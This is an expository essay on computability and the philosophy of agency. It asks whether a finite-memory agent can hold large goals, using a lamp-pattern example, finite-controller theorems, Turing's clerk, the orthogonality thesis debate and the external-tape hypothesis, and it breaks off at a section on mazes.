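# Unbounded external memory and the goals a finite agent can pursue

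## Finite controllers, external tapes and goals

The theory of computation classifies machines by the memory they can use. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve fewer problems than the same kind of machine with unlimited external memory. The same comparison seems to apply to goals, since an agent has to retain a goal somehow while it acts.

Suppose an agent with 20 bits of internal memory has to set a row of 1,000 lamps to a prescribed pattern of on and off. Its builders did not know the pattern when they built it. The agent sees the pattern only once, lamp by lamp, before it reaches the row. There are 2^1000 possible patterns, so recording an arbitrary one takes 1,000 bits, fifty times what the agent can hold. Can the agent pursue a goal too large for it to remember, and does the answer change if it can carry a notebook?

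### The controller and the tape

Without the notebook, the agent is a finite-state controller, which has finitely many internal states and a fixed rule for what to do in each. Such controllers are common in work on POMDPs (partially observable Markov decision processes), which model a world that the agent knows only through partial observations. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) defines a controller as a finite set N of nodes, a starting node n₀, an action mapping γ: N × Z → A and a transition function δ: N × Z → N, where Z is the set of observations and A the set of actions. At node n, on observation z, the agent performs γ(n, z) and moves to node δ(n, z). The current node is the agent's only memory of the past.

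*Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) measures the size of a controller in bits. A B-bit controller has at most 2^B memory states, so the lamp agent has 1,048,576. The paper also measures how much performance is lost to this limit, as the gap between optimal control and the best that any B-bit controller can achieve. 2^B states are enough for optimal control exactly when this gap is zero, and no redesign of the controller can reduce the gap without adding bits.

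A 20-bit controller has about a million states, enough to produce any one lamp pattern that its builders had put into γ beforehand. Ten bits would count its position in the row, and the rule would supply "on" or "off" at each place. This is why the pattern in the lamp task arrives only after γ is fixed.

A Turing machine joins a controller to a tape, a line of squares that each hold one symbol, with a head that reads and writes one square at a time. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, defines it as a tuple (Q, Σ, b, q₀, T, f):

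- Q is a finite set of states.
- Σ is a finite set of tape symbols.
- b, a member of Σ, is the blank symbol.
- q₀, a member of Q, is the start state.
- T is the set of halting pairs, each made up of a state and a symbol.
- f: Q × Σ → Σ × {−1, +1} × Q is the transition function.

In each cycle the machine reads the symbol σ under its head and looks up f(q, σ) = (σ′, m, q′). It replaces σ with σ′, moves one square left if m is −1 or right if m is +1, and enters state q′. It stops when its state and the symbol under the head form a pair in T. The machine's transition table lists all the values of f and never changes.

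Definitions of the Turing machine differ in their details. The machines in Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) had no halting state, because he wanted them to print the digits of a number forever. In 1947, Emil Post added a halting state and a tape that is unbounded in both directions. The later definitions are logically equivalent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*.

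In the definition of a controller, let the observation be the symbol under the head and the action be "write this symbol and move that way". Then γ and δ together are f. A Turing machine is therefore a finite-state controller in an unusual environment, one that preserves whatever the controller writes and always has room for more.

The encyclopedia's smallest example, T_Simple, has two states and writes 0101… on a blank tape, where a blank counts as 0. In state q₁ it writes 0, moves right and enters q₂. In state q₂ it writes 1, moves right and enters q₁. Its first three steps run as follows:

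| Step | State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state | Tape so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q₁ | 0 | 0 | right | q₂ | 0 |
| 2 | q₂ | 0 | 1 | right | q₁ | 01 |
| 3 | q₁ | 0 | 0 | right | q₂ | 010 |

A configuration of such a machine consists of its state, the contents of its tape and the position of its head at a given moment. After step 3, T_Simple is in state q₂, its tape contains 010 followed by blanks, and its head is on the fourth square. The configuration and the transition table together determine everything the machine does afterwards.

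Only the controller is finite. T_Simple has two states, yet it never enters the same configuration twice, because its head moves right at every step. With a tape of 1,000 squares, each holding 0 or 1, the 20-bit lamp agent has 2^20 × 1,000 × 2^1000 possible configurations, or roughly 2^1030. Each additional square more than doubles that number, while the number of internal states stays at 1,048,576.

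"Unbounded" describes the tape better than the common term "infinite", which suggests a store that already holds infinitely many things. At the start only finitely many squares are non-blank, and each step writes on one square, so after t steps the machine has filled at most t more. The starting condition matters because if someone could fill infinitely many squares in advance, the tape might hold the answers to problems that no machine can solve, and the controller would only have to look them up.

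Unlimited memory and unlimited time are both idealisations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ensure that no function counts as uncomputable merely because memory or time ran out; some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. For the lamp task, a thousand squares are enough to hold the pattern, and a machine with a tape of fixed length is still a finite-state machine, though a far larger one.

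A class of machines is Turing-complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, some machine in the class computes it too. A universal machine, by contrast, is a single machine that can imitate any other machine whose description is on its tape.

An unlimited tape does not make every finite controller universal. T_Simple has one and only writes 0101… for ever. Whether a controller is universal depends on its transition table. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) objects to a related confusion in work on language models, where many proofs of Turing-completeness let the model itself grow with the length of its input. Such proofs concern a family of ever larger machines. For the lamps, the family would contain a 1,000-bit agent for 1,000 lamps, a 2,000-bit agent for 2,000 lamps and so on, and we could not infer from it what the 20-bit agent can do.

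### What "goal" can mean

People use the word "goal" to mean a stored description, a test of success or a disposition that steers action. An agent may have any one of these without the others.

A stored description is a text, formula or string of symbols that specifies what is wanted. For the lamps, a sheet of paper with 1,000 marks on it would be enough. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use a distinction from linguistics to separate the form of a goal from its meaning, which in their main examples is an ordering of possible policies (ways of behaving) from better to worse. Two descriptions can differ in form but mean nearly the same thing, as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" do, though the second is easier to plan from. Form can also restrict meaning. Abel and Ho report an earlier theorem that, in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some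 way to divide policies into good and bad that no reward function can express if it depends only on the latest state of the world. More storage for the same kind of description would not help, because the limit comes from the language in which the goal is written.

A test of success sorts outcomes, or whole histories, into successes and failures. For the lamps, it accepts one arrangement out of 2^1000. The test can be definite even if nobody has stored it or is trying to pass it.

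A disposition is a standing tendency to act so as to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple theory that treats desires as dispositions of this kind. In its example, Janet craves a yellow mango but will not go shopping for one just now. She is not trying to get a mango, but she is disposed to, and would if it were less trouble. Critics think the theory counts too many dispositions as desires.

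Sometimes all three occur together. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent, a program that plans its actions with the help of a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program's planning module received this goal along with a summary of important events, and the agent went round the simulated town of Smallville, invited every resident and asked what they would like to do at the party. The goal was written down, there was an obvious test of success (whether the party took place), and the agent had a disposition that explains what its many conversations that day had in common.

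But a description can exist without guiding anyone's behaviour, as with a lamp pattern in a locked drawer. A disposition can also exist without a description. T_Simple is disposed to write alternating symbols, though nothing on its tape describes that pattern beforehand. An agent can also fail the test and still have the disposition. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that crosses a grid and misses its target, but still acts sensibly given its mistaken beliefs about the grid.

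Behaviour may not settle which goal an agent has, or whether it has one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random looks just like a mouse searching for cheese. They also ask how an observer could tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached, and conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure. The lamps present a similar difficulty even without that conclusion. An agent that sets all 1,000 correctly passes the test, but that single success doesn't show whether its goal was this particular pattern or to copy whatever pattern it met last.

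### How a goal can be too big

The lamp pattern is too big because its description is too long. Some patterns have short descriptions. "Alternate, starting with off" completely describes one of them, and a controller with two states can follow it to the end of the row. But such patterns are rare. There are fewer than 2^990 bit strings shorter than 990 bits, so in any given code fewer than one pattern in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten bits.

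Other goals have short descriptions but still outgrow any fixed memory, because pursuing them requires a record that can grow without limit. For example, an agent might have to watch a signal flash some number of times and then flash its own lamp the same number of times, round after round, with no upper limit on the number. A 20-bit controller has only 1,048,576 states, so if more counts than that are possible, two of them must leave it in the same state, and it will flash the same number of times for both.

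Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove (2021), in *Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs*, give an exact condition for when finite memory suffices for one large family of goals. Two players take turns moving along the edges of a graph forever. Every edge has a label, and a winning condition is a set of infinite label sequences. Some finite memory that tracks only the labels lets both players play optimally on every graph if and only if the winning condition is ω-regular, which means roughly that a finite automaton can check it.

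For any other condition, at least one player will need more than a finite memory of that kind in some game, but it may not be the player whose goal it is. Bouyer and colleagues mention conditions that, roughly, require some good event to keep recurring without ever-longer delays. The player who wants this can play optimally with no memory, while the opponent needs infinite memory to keep lengthening the delays. A very small agent may therefore be able to pursue a goal that no finite automaton can check.

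Some goals remain that no algorithm can compute. Suppose the row of lamps is endless and all the Turing machines are numbered. The agent must light lamp n if machine n ever prints a 0 and leave it dark otherwise, settling each lamp for good before going on to the next. This goal is easy to describe, and every lamp has a definite correct setting. But Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, and a longer tape doesn't change that. The row has to be endless because, with only 1,000 lamps, some controller has the correct pattern built in, though no general method can identify which one.

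### Three views of the small agent

The size of goals matters to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that, in principle, an agent's level of intelligence places almost no restriction on what its final goals can be. Bostrom grants that very complex motivations may need more memory than a very unintelligent system has. How much this exception narrows the thesis depends on how one views the agent with the notebook.

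One view is that memory limits an agent's goals, so an agent with 20 bits of memory can have only a small fraction of the goals a larger agent could have. A second view is that an external tape removes this limit, because the agent can write down a goal too large for its memory and read it one piece at a time. A third view is that a goal written on a tape need not be the agent's own, just as a clerk who copies letters need not want what the letter writers request.

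## The view that memory limits an agent's goals

### Bostrom's exception for memory

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which an agent can use to pursue any goal. He therefore treats every point on the graph as a logically possible agent, subject to some "weak constraints". The first is that complex motivations "would place significant demands on memory".

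Bostrom reworded the passage for his book *Superintelligence* (2014) but hardly changed the thesis itself. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon printed the two versions together in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014). The later version omits the word "weak". Bostrom still allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, but he no longer gives memory as the reason. He instead mentions memory a sentence later, among the things an agent may need to integrate its motivations with its decisions.

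Memory also affects which goals an agent would choose to keep. An agent usually has reason to preserve its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. One exception Bostrom lists is that an agent has reason to delete part of a goal if that part takes a lot of memory or processing and will probably never make a difference in any situation the agent meets. A shortage of memory could therefore lead an agent to simplify its goals even if it could hold the complicated version.

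Neither of Bostrom's versions explains what makes a motivation complex. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists several possible measures, including the length of a goal's description, its entropy (how unpredictable the goal state is) and the time and memory needed to achieve it. These measures give different results for the lamps. "All on" has a much shorter description than an arbitrary pattern, but both take a thousand switch settings to carry out. Entropy depends on what the builders expect. If they know that the pattern will be either all on or all off, the agent has to remember only one bit, however many lamps there are.

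### Cannon's semi-orthogonality hypothesis

In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012), Cannon had already objected to the word "weak". If a simple agent cannot have a complex purpose, then for any agent there are innumerable purposes beyond its capacity, and he did not see how anyone could call that a weak constraint. The new wording only partly satisfied him. Bostrom warns readers not to let the qualifications obscure the thesis. In Cannon's view, the qualifications strictly speaking defeat it, because indefinitely large regions of the space of goals cannot be combined with indefinitely large regions of the space of intelligence.

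Cannon proposed a replacement in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (2015). He argues that an intelligence may be simple because it has few resources for sensing, storing, processing or acting, or because it uses them badly, and that in either case it cannot have a goal that exceeds its "anatomical capacity". More complex intelligences can have a wider range of final goals, from simple to complex. On Bostrom's graph, the possible agents would therefore fill only the area under a rising line. Cannon draws the possible and impossible areas as equal, but his argument doesn't establish where the line runs.

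He also doubts that everything under the line is possible. Human intelligence is more complex than a butterfly's, but humans may be incapable of some goals for which butterflies are well adapted. The forum reply *As to “no reason to get complicated”, how would you know?* argues instead that intelligence sets no lower limit on a goal's complexity, though it may set an upper one, because an agent has to model a goal to some degree to hold it. Its writer can work out what a cow is trying to do, and could have pursued the same goals with a mind built to want only those.

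The forum post *a caveat to the orthogonality thesis* argues for a limit like Cannon's from a different starting point. An AI can steer towards something only if that thing appears in its sensory input or in its model of the world. A thermostat has no model of the world and senses only temperature, so no system as simple as a thermostat could maximise paperclips. It lacks concepts more than storage. The goal "more paperclips" is short, but a thermostat that could store a million past temperatures would still have no concept of a paperclip.

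How much this weakens the orthogonality thesis depends on whether memory is part of intelligence. Cannon says that a simple intelligence has only simple goals "by definition", which is true if the complexity of an intelligence includes everything it can store. But Bostrom's definition concerns skill, and an agent can have a large memory and very little skill. If the lamp agent is given 1,000 extra bits and a rule for copying them onto the row, it can hold any of the patterns while remaining just as bad at planning. A commenter on the thermostat post similarly argues that if we measure intelligence by how well a system optimises across many domains, enlarging its world model doesn't make it more intelligent unless its plans get better on average. Strictly, then, a small memory limits an agent's goals, but low intelligence limits them only when it comes with a small memory or a poor model of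 the world.

### The reply that the thesis concerns intelligent agents

Defenders of the thesis can accept that it fails for small agents without weakening it much. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong concedes at the start that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as being much less efficient, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if its goal takes "five planets worth of material" to describe, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks its goal. His narrower claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are "of feasible complexity" and do not refer to the agent's intelligence.

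Armstrong explains his focus on high intelligence by remarking that one can always make an agent stupider, meaning that a dull agent can have any goal a brilliant one can. On the memory view, whether this is true depends on how the agent is made stupider. It may well keep its goal if we impair only its planning, but if we take away 980 of its 1,000 bits of memory, it loses a goal that filled all of them. Armstrong's restricted thesis doesn't depend on the remark, however, since it makes no claim about dull agents.

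The practical use of the thesis doesn't depend on agents being unintelligent either. Armstrong says its main lesson for designers is that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom thinks that even extremely intelligent agents, "indeed especially" those, could have strange goals, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi or maximising paperclips. These goals all have short descriptions, and Bostrom adds that an AI with such a goal would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. A tight memory limit would therefore presumably rule out humanlike values before it ruled out counting sand. Cannon accepts most of this, and sees great value in the modest claim that possible minds vary in their goals far more than our experience of humans and animals suggests.

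So the reply protects the thesis where people mostly use it, and leaves the memory view standing as a claim about small agents.

### More preferences than descriptions

A commenter on the 2012 forum draft of Armstrong's paper, *General purpose intelligence*, stated the limit more generally. If a goal is a preference order over states of the world, there are uncountably many goals, and any countable means of expression can express only a vanishingly small minority of them. The commenter concluded that Armstrong was really defending an "Upscalability thesis", which says that if an agent with some goal is possible, so is a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal. This thesis only covers moving from less intelligence to more, so it is compatible with Cannon's rising line.

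The argument requires infinitely many states of the world, so that we can arrange some of them in an endless list of pairs. A preference order can rank either member of each pair higher, so the orders cover every endless sequence of yes-or-no choices. Cantor's diagonal argument proves that no list can contain all such sequences. We can, however, list every description, shortest first, because each is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Almost every preference order therefore has no description.

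A row of 1,000 lamps has 2^1000 possible patterns. Specifying one of them as a target takes 1,000 bits, but specifying an arbitrary ranking of all of them from best to worst takes about 10^304 bits. Even for this finite set, nearly all preference orders are too big for any memory that could physically exist.

Some of the available descriptions are also redundant. Abel and Ho point out that different utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome, can express the same preferences, for example when one is double the other. A store of B bits can hold at most 2^B different goals, and because of this redundancy it may hold fewer.

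The uncountability argument is poor support for the memory view because it doesn't depend on how much memory an agent has. It limits every agent that holds its goals as finite descriptions, even one with an unlimited tape, since the tape has only finitely many marks on it at any time. It also doesn't distinguish a 20-bit agent from one with a billion bits. To distinguish them, we need to count what each agent's memory can do.

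### Counting lamp patterns

Suppose the lamp agent has seen the whole pattern and the pattern is now gone. Every lamp in the row is off, as always at the start, and nothing else outside the agent depends on the pattern. The agent is in one of its 2^20 (1,048,576) states.

From here on the agent follows a fixed rule, and it faces the same dark row whatever the pattern was. Its present state therefore determines everything it sees and does until the end of the row, so each starting state leads to exactly one final arrangement of the lamps. The 1,048,576 starting states can lead to at most 1,048,576 arrangements, which is at most one in every 2^980 possible patterns. Only these patterns can be the agent's target, in the sense that it reliably produces them when asked.

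Random choices would not let an agent exceed the bound. An agent that tosses coins can produce any arrangement by luck, but if all patterns are equally likely, its chance of matching the one it saw is still at most one in 2^980. Some designs cannot even reach the maximum. If the lamps are not numbered and the agent uses ten bits to count its place in the row, it has ten bits left for the pattern and can choose among only 1,024 patterns.

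Requiring all 1,000 lamps to be correct may be too strict. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a looser standard with two parameters: a failure rate, which limits how far an agent may fall short of the best possible agent, and a maximum goal depth (roughly, the number of subgoals in a goal), beyond which the agent need not meet that standard. We can similarly relax the lamp task to require only 600 correct lamps. An agent that ignored the pattern and guessed would get about 500. Each arrangement that the agent can produce matches at most 2^971 patterns in 600 or more places, so all 2^20 arrangements together cover less than one pattern in 500. For every other pattern, a 20-bit agent will get more than 400 lamps wrong unless it is lucky.

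A pattern escapes the bound if the agent's rule has a short code for it. A single starting state can stand for "all on", or for any irregular pattern that the builders knew in advance. The bound limits how many patterns the agent can handle, not which ones. A 20-bit agent is too small to handle the whole range of patterns, any of which someone might ask for after the agent has left the workshop. Cannon's claim that a simple intelligence cannot have a goal beyond its capacity is therefore easier to defend as a claim about ranges of goals than as a claim about each goal on its own.

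### Behaviour that no finite memory can produce

The lamp bound would not apply to an agent with 1,000 bits for the pattern and ten for its place in the row. For some tasks, though, no finite number of bits is enough. In *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, Vardhan, a fellow of the research group Dovetail, describes exactly which behaviours no finite memory can produce.

A finite-state reactive agent is a controller that performs exactly one action for each observation. Computer scientists know the same device as a Mealy machine. A deterministic behaviour is a function f that assigns to each finite string of observations a string of actions. According to the theorem, some finite-state reactive agent produces f if and only if f meets three conditions:

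- It is length-preserving: f(u) has as many actions as u has observations.
- It is causal: f(u) is the beginning of f(uv) for every continuation v, so later observations never change earlier actions.
- It has finite memory: the possible histories fall into finitely many classes, where two histories belong to the same class if every continuation leads to the same further actions after either of them.

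For example, causality prevents an agent from choosing its first action based on whether the whole string of observations will have an even or odd length. The agent must act before it can know the length, so no amount of memory would help.

For the first half of the proof, suppose that a finite-state reactive agent produces f. The agent performs one action per observation and cannot take an action back, so f is length-preserving and causal. If two histories leave the agent in the same state, it will respond the same way to the same later observations. Hence there are no more classes than states, and f has finite memory.

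Now suppose that f meets the conditions, and build an agent whose states are the classes themselves. When the agent is in the class of history u and observes o, it moves to the class of the longer history uo and performs the last action in f(uo). Any history in the class gives the same result, since all of them have the same future. The agent's actions match f on the empty history, and if they match on a history u they also match on uo, so they match on every history. This agent also has the fewest states possible, because any agent whose actions match f needs at least one state for each class. Vardhan compares the finite-memory condition to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which similarly characterises the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise.

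An agent with fixed memory can carry out some behaviours that involve arbitrarily large numbers. Suppose the agent reads a binary number one digit at a time and, after each digit, reports the remainder when the number so far is divided by 3. If it reads 1, 0, 1, the numbers so far are 1, 2 and 5, and it reports 1, 2 and 2. The number eventually outgrows any fixed memory, but the agent only has to remember the current remainder. If that remainder is r and the next digit is b, the new remainder is that of 2r + b when divided by 3, so three states are enough however long the number gets.

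Another agent observes a stream of 0s and 1s and must perform action 1 whenever the count of 1s so far is a perfect square, and action 0 otherwise. On the stream 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 the counts are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the correct actions are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. This mapping from observations to actions is length-preserving, since the agent performs one action per observation, and causal, since each action depends only on what the agent has already seen.

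No finite controller can output 1 when the number of 1s so far is a perfect square and 0 otherwise. Suppose one history consists of i 1s and another of j = i + d 1s, with d > 0. We can pick k large enough that k² > i and 2k + 1 > d, then extend both histories by k² − i further 1s. The shorter history now has k² 1s, so the correct action is 1. The longer one has k² + d, which lies strictly between k² and the next square, k² + 2k + 1, so the correct action is 0. Because some continuation separates any two counts in this way, the controller needs a different memory state for each count, and there are infinitely many counts.

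If the 20-bit agent sees only 1s, it must have repeated a state by the time the count reaches 1,048,576, and from then on it cycles through a loop of some fixed length d. If it performs action 1 when the count is a square inside the loop, it will do so again d, 2d and 3d steps later. But a theorem that goes back to Fermat shows that four different squares cannot be equally spaced, so the agent must make a mistake before the count passes about 3.15 million. Another bit of memory would roughly double that figure, but no finite number of bits would prevent the mistake.

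The theorem concerns behaviours, and many different behaviours may satisfy the same goal. A goal is impossible for finite controllers only if they can produce none of the behaviours that would satisfy it. The perfect-square goal allows only one behaviour, so achieving the goal means producing that behaviour. A goal that allows more behaviours may be easy. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* includes a rule under which exactly half of the actions so far, rounded down, must be 1s. The number of permitted action strings grows very fast with their length, so no finite set of agents could produce them all, by the same sort of counting as for the lamps. Yet a single agent with two states can obey the rule forever by alternating 0 and 1. A tiny agent can also switch on exactly half of the lamps, although nearly 2^995 different patterns would satisfy that goal.

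### An assumption about the environment

The uncountability comment applies to any store of finite descriptions, wherever it is. The other arguments single out small agents and assume that an agent never gets back anything it writes outside itself. Cannon measures an agent's capacity by its anatomy. The agent in the theorem has no memory beyond its own states, and in the discussion of his post, Vardhan grants that the result would change if the environment could record the agent's actions and show them to it later.

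Once the pattern is gone, the agent cannot learn more about it by switching lamps on and off and reading them back, because every mark it makes depends only on the agent's state when the pattern disappeared. The proof fails only if the agent made its marks while the pattern was still in view.

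## The view that an external tape removes the limit

### Three states for a thousand lamps

Suppose the lamp agent carries a blank strip of paper, marks it while the pattern is still in view, and can tell when the pattern has ended. A controller with three working states can then set all 1,000 lamps correctly, whatever the pattern is.

| State | Sees or reads | Writes | Head moves | Does to the row | Next state |
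|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | pattern shows "on" | 1 | right | nothing | Record |
| Record | pattern shows "off" | 0 | right | nothing | Record |
| Record | pattern has ended | nothing | left | nothing | Rewind |
| Rewind | 0 or 1 on the strip | nothing | left | nothing | Rewind |
| Rewind | blank square | nothing | right | nothing | Set |
| Set | 1 on the strip | nothing | right | switches the lamp on, goes to the next | Set |
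| Set | 0 on the strip | nothing | right | leaves the lamp off, goes to the next | Set |
| Set | blank square | nothing | stays | nothing | Stop |

If the pattern is "on, off, on", the agent writes 101, moves back to the blank square in front of the first 1, reverses direction and copies the three digits onto the row. For 1,000 lamps, this takes 3,003 steps. The controller has four states, including Stop, which fit in two bits, leaving eighteen of the agent's twenty bits unused. The number 1,000 doesn't appear in the table, so the same controller could set ten lamps or a million.

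The limit of 2^20 arrangements applied because the agent's internal state determined everything it did once the pattern was gone. Here the controller is in the same state, Rewind, after every pattern, and only the strip differs. The pattern still takes 1,000 bits, but they no longer have to be inside the agent. If this is enough for the agent to have the pattern as its goal, then Cannon's "anatomical capacity" measures the wrong thing, and a small memory does not narrow the range of an agent's goals as long as it has paper.

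### Turing's clerk

The general form of the argument comes from Turing's 1936 paper. In section 9, he defends his definition of a computable number by asking what a person does when calculating one. His "computer" is a human clerk who writes on squared paper, like that in a child's arithmetic book. Turing treats the squares as a single line because he thinks computation does not need the second dimension.

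At each moment the clerk's behaviour depends on the symbols he is looking at and on his state of mind. He can take in only a limited number of squares at once, and can shift his attention only a limited distance in one step. Turing assumes that the clerk has finitely many states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and he would confuse them. Turing argues that this restriction does not seriously affect calculation, since more complicated states of mind "can be avoided by writing more symbols on the tape".

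He illustrates this with a long number. In most mathematical papers, a reader can recognise a theorem at a glance by its number. But if a very long paper cites Theorem 157767733443477, the reader has to compare that number with the one on the theorem figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil to avoid counting one twice. The ticks record how far the comparison has got, so the reader doesn't have to remember it. A clerk could check 1,000 lamps against a strip of paper in the same way.

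Turing then replaces the state of mind with a written note. The clerk can always stop, go away and forget all about the work, as long as he leaves instructions for continuing it. Turing imagines a clerk who never does more than one step at a sitting, so each note must enable him to carry out one step and write the next note.

The note can replace the state of mind because the clerk's state and the symbols he sees determine what he does next. His state is therefore the only fact about him that affects the rest of the calculation. There are finitely many states, so each can have a name of fixed length, which for the lamp agent would be 20 binary digits. A clerk who reads the right name can continue from where the calculation stopped. Turing joins the symbols on the tape and the note into a single string, the "state formula", and each state formula determines the next.

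The clerk still needs to be able to read the note and act on it. He follows the same rule in every session, and only his place in the work changes.

Turing's argument is about calculation. Applying it to goals requires a further premise, that an agent can pursue a goal by following some rule that picks its next action from what it has observed so far. If the rule is computable, some finite controller with a tape can follow it and so pursue the goal, however much of the past the rule takes into account, provided that the world does not change while the controller computes. Different rules may need different controllers, and a single controller that could follow all the computable rules would have to be a universal machine.

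### Nerve nets with a tape

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled the brain as a net of simplified neurons that either fire or do not. They remark near the end that such a net can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can if the net has a tape, scanners connected to its afferents (incoming nerves) and suitable efferents (outgoing nerves) to make the necessary movements. Without scanners and a tape, nets that contain loops can compute some of these numbers but not all.

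McCulloch and Pitts call this "easily shown" and give no proof. According to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2004), they had not explicitly defined what their nets could compute. The logician Stephen Kleene found their treatment of looped nets obscure and thought he had a counterexample to it. Working independently of it, he settled the question some years later by showing that the nets are equivalent to finite automata. A net without a tape therefore cannot track perfect squares either, however many neurons it has.

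People can easily leave the tape out when they state the claim. McCulloch himself did so when he later recalled, as Piccinini reports, that he and Pitts had treated the brain as a Turing machine and shown that a nervous system can compute any computable number.

McCulloch and Pitts also write that a system behaves purposively if its response to the difference between its incoming signals and some activity within the net reduces that difference. The standard that the system tries to meet is thus inside the net, which suggests that a net too small to hold the standard could not have the purpose. With a tape, though, the net needs to hold only one piece of the standard at a time. In its Set state, the lamp controller makes one lamp match a single digit and then moves on.

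### The world as the tape

Andrew Wells argues in *The External Tape Hypothesis*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, that people already have such a tape. He objects to a common view, which he finds in the work of Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor and Allen Newell, that the entire Turing machine is inside the head. On that view, the senses print reports on an inner tape, and thinking consists of operating on them. Wells argues that a neural network whose connections have stopped changing is a finite-state machine. If the brain is such a network, anyone who credits people with the power of a Turing machine has to find the tape somewhere else. He hypothesizes that the central nervous system is the finite control and that selected parts of the environment are the tape.

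Wells gives the example of a pedestrian told to go straight on to the first traffic lights and turn left. On the way there, we can think of a state of mind, "looking for traffic lights", as controlling the pedestrian's behaviour. When the lights appear, the pedestrian changes state and direction, just as a symbol on the tape can make a Turing machine's head reverse direction. If Wells is right, an agent's surroundings can serve as its tape without anyone supplying a special device.

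One objection Wells discusses is that symbols on a tape stay the same until the head returns, whereas things in the world change by themselves. He answers that theories that put the tape in the head face just as much difficulty. This defends his hypothesis against its rivals, but an agent that relies on its notes still needs them to last. Its performance depends on how often they change. If each mark on the lamp agent's strip has a one in a hundred chance of flipping before the agent reads it, about ten lamps will be wrong. If the agent writes every digit three times and follows the majority, and the marks flip independently, the expected number of wrong lamps falls to about 0.3. The controller would need only a few more states to do this.

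The computer scientist Yorick Wilks objected that the world, unlike a tape, is never blank. Wells replies that a tape doesn't have to be blank either, and that universal machines cannot work properly on a blank one. The definition requires only that the number of squares with something on them at the start be finite. This seems to mean that the world can be only finitely complex, and Wells is unsure whether that is a serious problem. He adds that human memory is never blank, so the objection applies equally to theories that treat memory as the tape. The lamp agent's difficulty is practical, because it uses blank squares to find the ends of its record. On paper that already has writing on it, the agent would need marks it could tell apart from everything else there.

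Wells takes more seriously the objection that the world has no fixed alphabet. A Turing machine has finitely many symbols, but the philosopher Robert Kirk pointed out that there is no definite limit to the kinds of thing that can count as a "3", such as a pattern of stones in the desert or a vapour trail in the sky. Wells suggests distinguishing a small set of basic symbols from the interpretations we put on combinations of them. A universal machine can imitate a machine with a much larger alphabet by writing each of that machine's symbols as a string of its own symbols. Many quantities in the world are also continuous. To address this, Wells appeals to categorical perception, the tendency to perceive continuously varying stimuli as belonging to separate categories. An agent that only has to store a goal can avoid most of these problems because it can choose two marks that are easy to tell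 apart.

Another objection is that the control of a Turing machine responds to its state and the symbol in front of it in a fixed way, which seems to rule out planning. Wells answers that a control with as many states as the brain can respond in very complex ways over long periods. Alternatively, he says, the hypothesis could allow some symbols inside the head, though he admits this may weaken its most radical version. His first answer doesn't apply to a controller with four states. But a small controller with a suitable table can plan on its tape, as a clerk can work out a route on paper before setting off.

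### Marks that come back

Vardhan's theorem covers every finite-state agent, including the controller of a Turing machine, so it might seem to count against the tape view. A commenter on his post raised this puzzle by asking how starting the head of a Turing machine on an empty tape differs from starting a finite automaton in a world that is effectively a tape.

Vardhan first replied that a Turing machine gets its power from its unbounded tape and that his agents have no such tape. The commenter answered that the memory didn't have to be internal. Vardhan then granted that an environment that records the agent's actions would change the result. He wrote that the agent and such an environment can together be arbitrarily powerful. We have to model the environment as well to decide whether the combined system is finite-state.

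The perfect-square task shows how the theorem and the tape view can both be right. The agent must perform action 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is a perfect square and action 0 otherwise. No finite controller can do this on its own. Suppose the controller also has a tape with one cell marked as home. The head stays there until the first 1 arrives, and after that it moves one step for every 1. When a 0 arrives, the head does not move and the controller repeats its last action.

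After k² 1s, the head is at home and there are k − 1 marks on the squares to its right. The head takes k steps to reach the first unmarked square, one step to mark it and k steps to return, for a total of 2k + 1, which is the difference between k² and (k + 1)². The controller therefore performs action 1 each time the head arrives home and action 0 on the rest of the trip. The mark next to home has to look different from the others so that the controller can tell when the head is about to arrive. The controller needs only a few states, and the agent still acts once for every observation.

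The theorem applies to the controller's response to everything it reads, including the tape, which takes only a few states. Its response as a function of the 0s and 1s alone would take infinitely many states, but the controller and the tape produce that response together, and the theorem doesn't limit what they can do together.

### Mazes and movable markers

An agent may need much less than a tape. The mazes in this line of research are finite pieces of a square grid. The agent can tell north from south, but it cannot tell apart junctions with the same openings. Searching a maze means visiting every junction.

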